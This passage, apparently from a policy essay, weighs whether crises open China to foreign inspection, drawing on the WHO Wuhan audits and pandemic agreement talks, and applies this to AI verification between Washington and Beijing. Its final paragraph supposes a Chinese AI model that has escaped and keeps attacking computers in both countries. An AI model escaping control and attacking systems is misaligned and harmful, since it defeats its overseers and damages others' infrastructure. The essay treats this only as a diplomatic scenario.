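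The pandemic is also only one case, and WHO did not inspect any other country in the same way. The United States might have refused an audit of Fort Detrick, much as it rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. China's refusal may therefore reflect how powerful states respond to accusations more than anything specific to Beijing. AI verification would also give Chinese experts access to American laboratories, which the Wuhan audits did not offer.

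### Help during a crisis and blame afterwards

The claim that a crisis makes Beijing more open to outsiders holds only in a narrower form. While a danger is still spreading, Beijing may accept foreign experts on negotiated terms if they can help contain the danger or offer something else Beijing needs. A crisis can also lead to rules for handling the next one. There is much less evidence that a crisis would make Beijing open an accused institution to outsiders after the danger at home had passed.

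The rules that follow a crisis may not be very intrusive either. In April 2021, New Zealand urged all WHO members to commit to giving independent experts rapid access to the sites of future outbreaks (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *New Zealand comments delivered by UN Permanent Representative*). The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 contains no such right of access. In July 2026, members were still negotiating its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them (WHO, 2026).

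After an AI accident, Washington would probably do better to ask for help first. If a Chinese model had escaped and was still attacking computers in both countries, American officials could ask how to recognise its copies and shut them down. Beijing would have its own reasons to answer quickly. It would find it much harder to hand over the developer's training records, especially if American politicians were already demanding compensation. Beijing would be more likely to share them if an earlier agreement barred the use of such records in claims for damages.
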